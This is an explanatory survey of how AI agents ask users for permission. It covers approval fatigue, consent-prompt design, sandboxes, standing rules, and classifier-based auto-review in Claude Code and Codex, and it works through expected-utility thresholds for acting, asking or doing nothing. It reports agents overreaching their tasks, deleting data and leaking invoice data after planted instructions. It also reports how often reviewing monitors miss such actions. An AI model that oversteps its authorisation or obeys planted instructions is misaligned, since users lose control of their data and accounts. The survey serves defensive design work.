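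Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which shows that the same product can get people to disagree with it. This doesn't mean they are 13 times as good at spotting danger in a plan, because people also reject plans that are safe but not what they want. A plan is about the user's own goals, so they are likely to have an opinion on it, and rejecting it may get them a better plan. The editable plans in Magentic-UI and Cocoa appeal for the same reason.

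The 97% figure also excludes actions that users are no longer asked about. Anthropic reports that 62% of users had either turned on the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

In Salerno and colleagues' survey of programmers, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skim them, and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee felt the prompts defeated the purpose of working faster, because "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

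Developers who carefully review the code their agents write don't seem to be much more careful when approving the agents' actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of action, such as running destructive commands or reading files that contain passwords. Overall, 64% of developers often approved at least one type without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code and 67% among everyone else, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

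Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Wu and colleagues suspected that heavy users might both hear of more problems and approve more carelessly, but the gap remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show what causes the gap, but it casts doubt on training courses about agent risks as a remedy.

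However, developers who inspected diffs, which show a file's old and new lines together, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without checking them. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, which an approval prompt for a shell command often doesn't provide.

Attention may also decline when people review finished work. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code that agents had submitted to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from people's first reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written code fell in the same projects, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient in general.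 But the agents may have improved, and the study didn't directly measure the quality of their code. Even in the later half, most reviews of agents' code didn't end in approval.

Careless approvals can mislead others besides the user. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, the agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy allows. Software that learns from a user's clicks could also be misled. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference, so an inbox agent shouldn't take 50 quick approvals as evidence that its user is happy for it to delete anything.

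### Prompts that don't explain the action

Of the 290 reports of file damage that Zhong and colleagues collected, 105 involved a failure in the user's review. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt gave too little information for a sensible decision. A few reports involved both.

In one example, a user asks Codex to replace a word in a file outside the project. Codex asks to run a dense shell script that checks whether the file exists, replaces the word and then searches for the result. One option lets the user approve the script and not be asked again about "sed -i", a command that edits files directly. A user who picks that option to change one word also agrees to later edits they haven't seen.

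Short commands can be just as hard to judge. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the command runs whatever code is in the script, which the prompt doesn't show. Building a program can also run code from a component that someone else has tampered with. In Zhong and colleagues' example, that code reads the user's private login key while the prompt shows only an ordinary build. Reading the prompt more carefully wouldn't tell the user what the command would do.

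Zhong and colleagues conclude that frequent prompts with too little information push people to allow everything. This is understandable, because if reading a prompt doesn't help someone tell a safe command from a dangerous one, reading the next hundred is mostly a waste of time.

The reports can't show how well consent prompts work overall, because people seldom post about a deletion they refused. But the reports do suggest that many users had no working approval step by the time something went wrong.

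### When acceptable steps add up to an unacceptable result

An attentive user who understands every prompt can still approve something they would have refused. Suppose the inbox agent makes three requests over half an hour:

1. Label the airline's messages "Promotions".
2. Move everything labelled "Promotions" that is older than six months to the bin.
3. Empty the bin.

The user agrees to the label because it is harmless and easy to change. They agree to the move because they asked for it. They agree to empty the bin because it seems like a sensible way to finish. This permanently deletes the booking confirmations, although no single prompt was about deleting them.

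*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an attack. A user asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send it to the auditor. The user has approved that recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name looks ordinary. The user can see the problem only by connecting the file to the invoice data that went into it.

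A complete log would contain that connection, but the user would have to find it. Hossain and colleagues instead built a prompt around the consequence of the action. It follows four principles:

- Quote the user's original instruction, so they don't have to remember it.
- Show the exact action, taken from the software's own record rather than the agent's description. If the details change after approval, check again.
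- Combine the action with the relevant earlier steps in one statement. For the invoices, this says that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer them to the auditor.
- Link every claim to its evidence, and show when evidence is missing.

The statement doesn't tell the user whether the action breaks their rule. They still have to compare it with the instruction above it.

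Hossain and colleagues tested this prompt against three others with 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each design. Each volunteer judged six safe requests and six unsafe ones.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 |
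| Details, the user's instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further. After adjustment, the design that did this was 7.9 percentage points better than the one before it, but the plausible range runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. The two designs did equally badly on requests that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, with volunteers approving 7 of 30 unsafe ones under each. One sentence may be too short to explain such a chain.

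The volunteers probably paid more attention than they would in real life, because half the requests were unsafe. In Anthropic's test, each person saw one dangerous command among many ordinary prompts, and 86% approved it. The studies differ too much to compare directly, but Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when unsafe requests are rare. Nobody has yet shown that people keep reading consequence-oriented prompts after seeing fifty of them.

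The consequence shown on the screen may also be wrong. The volunteers saw accurate statements, but in real use a program would have to work out the consequence by tracking which files came from which. In a separate test with 120 forbidden actions, Hossain and colleagues' program identified 107, missed seven and reported six as uncertain. A reassuring but incomplete statement may be worse for users than none, because it could give them false confidence, as the green check marks did in the Microsoft study.

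### Two prompts for the inbox

Here is a poor prompt for the last of the inbox agent's three requests:

> Allow this action?
>
> empty_folder("Bin")
>
> [Allow] [Always allow] [Deny]

The user can see that the agent would empty the bin, but not how many messages are in it, where they came from, or whether any of them matter. Choosing "Always allow" is also a much bigger decision than letting the agent empty the bin once, yet it is the button a tired user is most likely to want because it would stop the interruptions.

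A better prompt might look like this:

Suppose a user asks an agent to "delete promotional mail older than six months", and it moves 3,140 messages from 80 senders to the bin. Before deleting them permanently, the agent could show a prompt that quotes the original request, states that the user did not ask it to empty the bin, and warns that the messages can't be restored afterwards. The prompt could also point out that 212 of the messages are from an airline and that 14 of those contain a booking reference, so that the user can check them before deciding. The user could then keep the messages in the bin, view them by sender, or delete them permanently. If the user didn't answer, the messages would stay in the bin.

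This prompt connects the pending action with the agent's earlier sorting, where the mistake happened. It also makes refusing easy. Keeping the messages in the bin doesn't undo any useful work, and the user can still look through them. A user who is away from the computer loses nothing by not answering, at least until the mail service empties the bin automatically.

The line about booking references is the most useful but also the least reliable. The mail program can count messages and senders exactly, but it can only estimate which messages are important. A simple search for booking references would find some airline confirmations but miss a concert ticket. The "View by sender" button should therefore appear even when the software finds nothing suspicious, and the prompt should never describe the remaining messages as safe to delete.

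A prompt that explains a consequence properly also takes time to read, so it is practical only if designers use it rarely. At the median of 33 seconds in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, answering one for each of the 80 senders would take about 44 minutes, a good part of the evening the agent was supposed to save. A single prompt for the whole bin would take less than a minute, or a few minutes if the user opens the list.

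## What can replace an approval prompt for every action?

If an agent can show only a few well-explained prompts, something else has to handle its other actions. Products now offer three replacements, often in combination. A *standing rule* allows or forbids a kind of action in advance, such as "never send email". A *confined workspace*, which engineers call a sandbox, limits the files, programs and websites the agent can reach. In *automatic review*, a second AI model checks actions just before they happen.

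| | Who decides | When | What the user can foresee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | The user | Before each action | That action, if the prompt explains it | An interruption every time |
| Standing rule | The user or the vendor | Before the job | Which kinds of action will run, stop or need a prompt | Deciding about cases that haven't come up yet |
| Confined workspace | Whoever sets it up | Before the job | What the agent can't touch | Set-up, and exceptions when the job needs something outside |
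| Automatic review | A model applying a written policy | Just before each action | Roughly what it will block | Some wrong decisions, and extra computing |

### ChatGPT's permission levels

The simplest standing rules are ready-made levels. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four for connected apps, such as a mailbox:

- Always ask: ChatGPT asks before reading information or changing anything.
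- Allow read actions: it reads freely but asks before making changes.
- Allow low-risk actions: it also makes low-risk changes without asking. It may ask about riskier ones or refuse them.
- Allow all actions: it does anything the app supports without further prompts.

The standard account-wide menu leaves out the last level, but users may be able to choose it for a single app or account. Someone could therefore give ChatGPT more freedom in an old account full of newsletters than in their work account. Some approval prompts also include a button that raises the level, so a user who only wanted to get past one prompt can end up setting a rule for all later ones.

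The first two levels are easy to predict because they depend mostly on whether an action reads or changes something. The third depends on OpenAI's judgement of risk. OpenAI's examples of actions that may need more review include sending a message, deleting a file or record, changing sharing settings and buying something. A user who chooses the third level for the inbox job can't be sure whether ChatGPT will move old promotions to the bin, ask first or refuse.

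### What happened when people wrote their own rules

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people do better when they write their own permission rules. In August 2026, 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, calendar tasks and a trip to the airport. The assistant attempted 18 actions, of which 11 were necessary for the day's tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with the trip budget or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

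One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, an AI model allowed eight actions and passed the other ten to the user. People in the third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Five harmless actions outside these categories ran automatically.

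| | Approve every action | Automatic judgement | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including writing rules (seconds) | 142 | 120 | 129 |
| Overreach approved when the assistant asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People who set their own rules blocked the least overreach. After statistical adjustment, they blocked 20.1 percentage points less than those who approved every action (confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). They also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automatic judgement, but that difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups let most of the necessary actions through, and their ratings of how much control they had did not differ reliably.

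The rules did little because most of them postponed the decision. Of the 140 rules, 114 were set to "ask", 16 to "never" and 10 to "allow". Even for private information, 23 of the 35 people chose "ask", although "never" would have blocked two overreaching actions and no necessary ones.

When the assistant did ask, these people said yes more often than the other groups. Selection could explain part of the difference, since they saw prompts only for the kinds of action they hadn't already allowed or banned. But even if every action they weren't asked about is counted as a refusal, their approval rate is 54%, still the highest of the three groups. Writing a rule may have made them feel that they had already been careful, but Yan's experiment can't show whether it did. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule led the assistant to ask about an overreaching action that the same person had earlier said it should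 never take, and the person approved it in 24 of them.

Some of these approvals were probably sensible. Yan counted anything outside the assigned task as overreach, including a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight. When asked, 84% to 100% of each group approved the call. Their approval authorised it, and many travellers would be glad of it. The approvals for permanently deleting an old work timesheet are harder to defend. They came from 17 of 29 people with an "ask" rule, compared with 12 of 34 in the group that had to review every action by hand.

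The participants also had no real money or messages at stake, and 19 of the 35 people with their own rules joined after random assignment had ended. The result was similar among the 16 who had been assigned at random.

The experiment doesn't show how well automatic blocking works, because the model in the second group never blocked anything. It passed all seven overreaching actions to the user, along with three necessary ones. If it had blocked all ten, it would have stopped every case of overreach but also the three necessary actions. People who saw ten prompts instead of 18 weren't more likely to refuse overreach, though an 11-minute session was probably too short to cause much approval fatigue.

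### Rules that are too weak or too broad

Programmers often make the opposite mistake and allow too much. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands. It says 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same thing. OpenAI found similar rules among its own staff, including one that always allowed Codex to start a second copy of itself with no restrictions.

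In both cases, people had to set a rule without knowing what it would cover. Yan's participants kept their options open, while the programmers wanted the interruptions to stop. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as ones that depend on the recipient or the amount. If a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the software could propose a rule for that person and ask the user to confirm it, because repeated approvals may only be a sign of fatigue.

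A rule also works only if the software recognises the actions it covers. Yan built a program that used an AI model to sort tools into categories by their descriptions. When told to block a category, the program missed 14% of the tools that belonged there and blocked 4% of those that didn't. The test was designed to include ambiguous and high-risk tools, so the error rate might be lower in everyday use. But a user who has chosen "never delete" would reasonably expect no misses.

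The vendor can also set rules for all users. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, for an agent that works in the user's web browser, lists actions the agent may not take in any mode, including making purchases, creating accounts and permanently deleting files or messages. The agent must also get explicit permission before it enters potentially sensitive information into a website. In the inbox job, the ban on permanent deletion covers the emptied bin, and the permission rule covers the phone number on the unsubscribe form. The user doesn't have to anticipate either.

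Such a list is easy to predict because it is short and doesn't change with the user's settings. But the guide doesn't explain whether ordinary software enforces the list or the model is only instructed to follow it. This greatly affects how much a user should rely on it.

### Confined workspaces

A confined workspace makes many approval prompts unnecessary because it prevents most harmful actions. Codex, for example, normally runs commands within limits that the computer's operating system enforces. The agent can read files, change those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. If it tries to change a file elsewhere, the operating system blocks the attempt regardless of the agent's reasoning.

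*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the workspace and needed no approval. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user.

When an agent is confined to a workspace, the user can foresee that everything outside it will stay as it was, but not what will happen inside, where the agent might still delete the wrong file. Confinement therefore works best with checkpoints or version control, which can restore what the agent damages there.

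Anthropic calls this approach safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. According to Trębacz and colleagues, the actions that get held up are often ordinary network requests or simple scripts. Users find this frustrating, and some turn the limits off, so a workspace that is too restrictive for the job can leave them with no protection.

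A workspace can also confine less than users expect. Anthropic warns that Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's file-editing tools and any connected outside tools run directly on the user's computer. To confine those as well, the user has to run the whole program in a container or a virtual machine, which is a separate computer simulated in software. Even then, an agent with network access can leak whatever it can read.

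This sort of workspace does little for the inbox job, because the agent has to act outside it, changing a mailbox on the mail company's server and submitting unsubscribe forms on strangers' websites. The nearest equivalent is to limit the agent's access to the account. It could have tools to search mail and move messages to the bin, but none to send mail or empty the bin. Setting this up takes little effort for one mailbox, but much more for an assistant that also handles travel, shopping and a calendar.

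### How Claude Code's auto mode works

Anthropic introduced auto mode on 24 March 2026 for programmers who were tired of approving commands but didn't want to turn off all checks. It divides the agent's actions into three tiers:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, run without review. So do actions that match a narrow rule the user has set.
2. Changes to files inside the project also run without review, because the user can inspect and reverse them with version control.
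3. A second model, called the classifier, reviews everything else, including most shell commands, web requests, connected tools and the starting of helper agents.

When a user turns on auto mode, the program sets aside rules that allow almost any command. Otherwise, the commands that can do the most damage would bypass the classifier.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent couldn't cause a bad decision by, for example, writing that the user had already agreed. Leaving out the tools' output protects the classifier from misleading text on web pages, but it also removes useful information. If an agent cancels a job the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

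The review has two stages. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reviews the same material again with more careful reasoning. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower check is rarely needed.

A blocked action doesn't usually interrupt the user. The agent receives a notice that the classifier blocked the action, with an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around the block. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* says that auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action, and that users can't change either threshold.

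OpenAI's version, Auto-review, combines a confined workspace with a model that reviews only requests to go outside it. In the sample of 10,000 actions, the model approved 713 of the 720 requests. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven denied requests and stopped to ask the user about the other three. The user was therefore interrupted three times instead of 720, though OpenAI says the ratio depends on the work and the settings.

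### How often the reviewer is wrong

In Anthropic's March tests, auto mode mistakenly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by the company's own employees' agents, or about 40. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 such actions in a day would be mistakenly blocked about four times, and most of those times it would only have to try again.

Auto mode also missed 17% of real overreach, but this estimate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The first stage alone missed 6.6% but blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions. Anthropic accepted more missed overreach in return for far fewer mistaken blocks, but a user with valuable files might prefer a different balance.

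In August, auto mode blocked 89% of planted commands, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only six that auto mode would have allowed, so adding their approval to auto mode would have made almost no difference. Auto mode's block rate also stayed the same however long the session lasted.

These figures don't show that auto mode improved between March and August. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the March cases were real attempts to help that went too far. The March cases are harder to judge because the reviewer has to work out what the user agreed to as well as what the command does.

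Anthropic also looked at sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because another model graded the harm, and because users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work.

Anthropic ran or commissioned all these comparisons of a product it sells. The software developer Simon Willison was sceptical in March but accepted in August that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he also pointed to the 11% of planted commands it missed and asked for more independent confirmation. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

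On 22 October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. This brings automatic review to people who have never written code, although the published data is only about Claude Code. The reasoning behind the second tier also applies less well outside coding, because a programmer can compare two versions of a file and restore the old one, but few people can do anything similar with their mailbox or calendar.

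### Does automatic review make the limits hard to predict?

A user might reasonably object that automatic review replaces a limit they can know with a judgement they have to guess. Willison (2026) made part of this case in *Auto mode for Claude Code* on the day of the launch. He distrusted AI-based protection against planted instructions because it is not deterministic, so the same input may not always give the same answer. He preferred a workspace that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. OpenAI makes a similar concession about Auto-review, which Trębacz and colleagues say "sacrifices determinism for expressivity".

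The written policy changes too. In March, auto mode's default rules blocked an agent from uploading changes directly to a project's main branch, the version that everyone else works from. By version 2.1.211, the defaults allowed it, subject to checks on the upload's contents. A programmer who still relied on the first rule after updating would have been wrong. Other updates added restrictions, such as a block on deleting shared temporary files by pattern instead of by name.

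Limits that users state in conversation are also less secure than they seem. If someone writes "don't deploy until I've reviewed it", the classifier enforces that only while the message remains in the context.

Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* says that when the classifier blocks an action, the only reason shown in most sessions is "Blocked by classifier". Without an explanation, users can't easily predict what the classifier will block next.

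Much of this has a good answer. Users can print the full default rules, and their own modified version, with a single command. OpenAI's *Auto-review* links to the exact policy its reviewer follows. More importantly, Claude Code applies users' own "ask" and "deny" rules before the classifier evaluates an action. A deny rule holds in every mode, even the one that skips all other checks, and the classifier can't override it. A programmer who never wants the agent to upload anything can make that a fixed rule and leave less important actions to the classifier.

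Manual approval isn't a very predictable limit either, because what gets through depends on how carefully the user is still reading by the fiftieth prompt. An automated reviewer that checks commands with the same care every time may be easier to plan around, even if nobody can predict exactly how it will judge a particular one.

The reply works best for people who know which actions to prohibit and how to write the rule. Even they can leave gaps, for example by blocking the delete tool but not the shell. Printing the policy shows what the reviewer is supposed to do, but not how it will interpret a vague request. The objection therefore holds for actions that must never happen, which need a fixed limit. It is less convincing for the hundreds of routine actions where the realistic alternative is a user clicking "Allow" without reading.

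### What commercial agents lack

Few products give ordinary users a manageable way to combine fixed limits with automatic review. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems and tried out five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes. It found that these agents tended to offer either frequent prompts or review by a model that users could barely see or control.

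Some settings were misleading. In the Claude chatbot, a user could mark a tool "Needs approval", but Claude sometimes approved an action itself, such as creating an email draft, without telling the user. The user could stop this only by removing access to the tool. In Claude Cowork, permission to use a folder stayed with the old session, and Michael and Roesner found no way to withdraw it within the app. Codex had a clear switch for automatic review, but it applied to every tool in the session, so a user couldn't turn it on for web requests and still approve file changes by hand.

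In chat mode, ChatGPT asked for approval for every action that had a permission setting. But in agent mode, where it controlled a browser on a remote computer, users couldn't set permissions for that browser. It could open Gmail there without the permission it needed in chat mode.

Michael and Roesner did these tests in May and June 2026, and the products have changed since. For example, they found no way to approve ChatGPT's actions in advance, but the levels described on OpenAI's current help page allow this. They also had to judge the agents from outside, because the companies don't publish how all of their permission systems work.

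Michael and Roesner looked for three qualities in 21 research proposals: little effort for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement that doesn't depend on an AI's judgement. Each quality appeared in about half of the proposals, but none fully achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, and most of the commercial agents did better on this.

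Those three qualities are difficult to combine. "Keep anything important" takes no effort to write, but ordinary software can't enforce it. A precise rule about senders, dates and folders is easy to enforce, but the user has to think of the right senders. For the inbox, one sensible arrangement would divide the limits according to how precisely the user can state them:

| Limit | What could enforce it | What the user can foresee |
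|---|---|---|
| Never send mail or empty the bin | Give the agent no tool for either | Neither will happen |
| Leave mail from the last six months alone | Software that checks each message's date | Recent mail will stay where it is |
| Enter only my email address on unsubscribe pages | Software that compares each entry with the address and asks about anything else | A prompt whenever a page wants more |
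| Keep bookings and receipts | A reviewing model, plus the user's own look at the list of senders | Most will stay, but some may end up in the bin |

The first three limits hold even if the model misunderstands the request, while the last relies on judgement because nothing more exact is available. But these limits work only if the agent has no other way into the account. If it also has an unrestricted browser signed in to the mailbox, it can empty the bin there.

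## When should an agent act, ask or do nothing?

Fixed limits define what an agent must never do. Within those limits, it has to decide case by case whether to act, ask the user or do nothing. A rule from 1999 calculates the choice from how likely the user is to want the action and how bad each mistake would be. The rule works well for actions the user can undo, but for permanent ones it depends heavily on whether users read the agent's questions before answering.

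### Horvitz's principles and LookOut

In a *mixed-initiative system*, either the user or the software may start the next action. In 1997, Shneiderman and Maes debated whether people should operate software or delegate to it. Two years later, Horvitz argued in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* that designers should combine the two. He thought the agents of the time guessed badly at what users wanted, ignored the consequences of being wrong, acted at bad moments and gave people too few ways to guide or correct them.

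His twelve principles respond to those complaints. Several cover when to act: an agent should allow for its uncertainty about the user's goal, weigh the benefits of acting against the drawbacks, ask when a question would resolve an important doubt, and consider whether the user can spare the attention. Others limit the damage from bad guesses. Users should be able to start or stop the service directly, dismiss it easily and refine its results, and an agent that is unsure should do less but do it correctly. Under the remaining principles, automation should be clearly better than doing the job by hand, and agents should be polite, remember recent exchanges and keep learning.

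Horvitz illustrated them with LookOut, an assistant that ran on top of Microsoft Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated from its text how likely they were to want their calendar. Depending on the estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit and save. If it couldn't work out a day and time, it showed the most relevant week instead of guessing.

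LookOut also waited longer before offering help with longer messages, because people spent more time on them before they wanted help. In one mode, an animated character asked its question aloud, and if nobody answered, it made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

When LookOut guessed wrong, the user got an unwanted window. An agent clearing out a mailbox must also choose whether to act, ask or do nothing, but some of its mistakes do far more harm.

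### The expected-utility rule

The *expected utility* of an option is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up. Let *p* be the probability that the user wants an action, given what the agent knows. Let *V* be the value of a wanted action, *L* the loss from an unwanted one and *q* the cost of a question, and count doing nothing as zero. If users always answer correctly, the options are worth:

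- Act: pV − (1 − p)L
- Ask: pV − q
- Do nothing: 0

Asking is better than doing nothing when p is above q/V. Acting is better than asking when the expected loss from a mistake, (1 − p)L, is smaller than the loss from asking, q, which means p is above 1 − q/L. Horvitz's version is more general. It gives each option one utility if the user has the goal and another if they don't, so it can include the harm of failing to help someone in a hurry.

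Suppose that for the inbox a wanted action is worth 10 points, a question −1, a wrong archive −2 and a wrong permanent deletion −90. These values are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Action | Do nothing | Ask | Act without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | p below 0.1 | p from 0.1 to 0.5 | p above 0.5 |
| Delete permanently | p below 0.1 | p from 0.1 to about 0.99 | p above about 0.99 |

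The lower threshold is the same for deleting and archiving because a careful user's answer prevents the mistake, however bad it would have been. The upper threshold differs a lot. The agent should delete without asking only if it expects to be wrong less than once in 90 times, but it can archive without asking even if it expects to be wrong almost half the time. If it is 80% sure that the user has no use for a clothes shop's old mail, it should archive the mail immediately but ask before deleting it permanently.

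### When users approve without reading

In Anthropic's test, people refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Suppose the inbox agent's users catch the same share of wrong deletions and never refuse a wanted one. If *c* is the share they catch, asking is now worth:

pV − q − (1 − p)(1 − c)L

With the inbox values, this comes to 10p − 1 − 77.76(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.897. Acting becomes better than asking when p reaches 0.918. Asking is therefore the best option only when p is between about 0.90 and 0.92, and below that range the agent should do nothing.

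| Wrong deletions the user catches | Do nothing | Ask | Delete without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | p below 0.10 | 0.10 to 0.99 | p above 0.99 |
| Half | p below 0.84 | 0.84 to 0.98 | p above 0.98 |
| 17% | p below 0.89 | 0.89 to 0.93 | p above 0.93 |
| 13.6% | p below 0.90 | 0.90 to 0.92 | p above 0.92 |
| 5% | p below 0.90 | Never | p above 0.90 |

The 17% row uses Anthropic's figure for people early in a session, and the 5% row uses its figure for people after 50 or more prompts. With these values, asking is never the best option if users catch fewer than one in nine wrong deletions.

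Making questions less burdensome hardly helps. If the agent put 16 questions on one list, so that each imposed a sixteenth of the burden, the lower threshold would fall only from 0.90 to 0.89, because nearly all the expected loss comes from wrong deletions that users approve.

Undo helps much more. If the agent moves mail to the bin and the user restores whatever shouldn't be there, the loss from a mistake might be 2 instead of 90. At p = 0.8, moving the mail without asking is worth 7.6, compared with 7 for asking a perfectly careful user about permanent deletion and about −8.6 for asking a careless one.

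But undo also requires the user's attention, only later. If users notice nine out of ten mistakes before the bin empties, the average loss from a mistake is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 90, or 10.8. The threshold for acting without asking a careful user then rises from 0.5 to 0.91. A designer therefore needs to know both an action's reversibility class and how likely the user is to look in time.

The table also implies that an agent needs to be 99% sure before it deletes mail without asking if the user is perfectly careful, but only 92% sure if the user is careless. The arithmetic is right, since a question adds little if the user would approve anything. But it would be a bad policy, because people would lose their say over permanent deletions just because they had stopped reading prompts.

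*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) adds a fourth option to Horvitz's three, which is to offer a suggestion or draft that the user can reject. It also argues that a lack of authorisation can't be treated only as a penalty, because a large enough benefit would outweigh it. In the inbox example, suppose the agent can't reach the user and values a wanted deletion at 1,000 instead of 10. Acting is then better than doing nothing whenever p is above 90/1,090, or about 0.08, so the agent would permanently delete mail even if there were a 90% chance that the user wanted to keep it. The agent should therefore use the calculation only to choose among actions the user has already authorised.

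### Where the probability comes from

The rule needs *calibrated* probabilities: an agent that says it is 90% sure should be right about 90% of the time. Small errors matter when the agent is almost certain. An agent that is 99% sure a careful user wants a permanent deletion would expect to gain 0.1 by not asking. If it is right only 94% of the time, it loses 4.4 on average.

That level of accuracy is hard to reach. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a model to predict which personal data people would let an agent share. It correctly predicted 85.1% of 7,563 decisions by 181 people. On the 25.9% of requests where the model was most confident, it was right 94.4% of the time, which would be enough for archiving but is well below 99%. The decisions in the test were probably easier to predict than average, because it included only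 cases where people had said "always" or "never".

Accuracy also varied widely between people, from 97.6% for the most predictable fifth of users to 69.7% for the least predictable fifth. One person readily shared data about travel and health but tended to refuse for shopping and finance, and the model predicted only 49% of that person's decisions correctly. A user like that might keep every travel email and no shopping ones, and the agent would generalize wrongly from whichever kind it saw first.

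An agent built on a language model may choose what to do without calculating p, and its choices can be erratic. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models 156 short scenarios in which they could act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse. Presenting the same decision in equivalent formats changed how often one model chose to act by 52.5 percentage points. On a subset of 48 scenarios, the models also had to carry out the task with simulated tools, and every model asked less often than when it was judging a proposed action. One model's rate of asking fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear, but a team that only asks its model what it *would* do may overestimate how often it will ask before acting.

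The same models were much better at following written rules. When a policy specified when to ask, the three models that Pochampally tested scored between 97% and 100%. A designer who has worked out sensible thresholds should therefore write them down as rules for particular actions ("archive without asking, but always ask before emptying the bin") rather than expect the model to weigh the trade-offs each time.

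### Who decides what a mistake costs?

LookOut came with default utilities. Users could change these or set the two thresholds directly, but both are hard to do, because few people know whether losing a booking confirmation is 90 or 900 times as bad as answering a needless question. If it is 900 times as bad, the agent should delete without asking only when the chance of a wrong deletion is below 1 in 900.

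*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes a "delegation envelope" that contains only actions likely enough to be authorised, with a threshold that rises with the harm an action could do. Someone still has to decide how severe each action is. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that policy should define what counts as high impact and attach that label to specific tools, so that the model doesn't have to guess from the wording of a request. A mail company could do this fairly easily, since it knows which of its operations are permanent. It wouldn't know which messages matter to a particular user, but it could at least stop an agent from treating deletion as low impact because the user wrote "just get rid of it".

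How much a question disrupts work also varies. Horvitz already recognised that interrupting someone deep in another task is more disruptive. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, consider one person supervising several agents, each of which can ask, search for the answer itself or continue with other work. They prove that no rule based on each agent's situation alone can always be optimal, because a question from one agent can delay the answer to another's. An agent with other work to do may be right to ask early, because the answer can arrive while it is busy.

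Each time a search fails, the next one is less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 60% chance that old messages show whether the user needs a shop's receipts, and that each search has a 50% chance of finding this evidence if it exists. The first search has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 21% chance, and if that fails too, the third has a 14% chance. After a few failures, the agent should probably ask the user.

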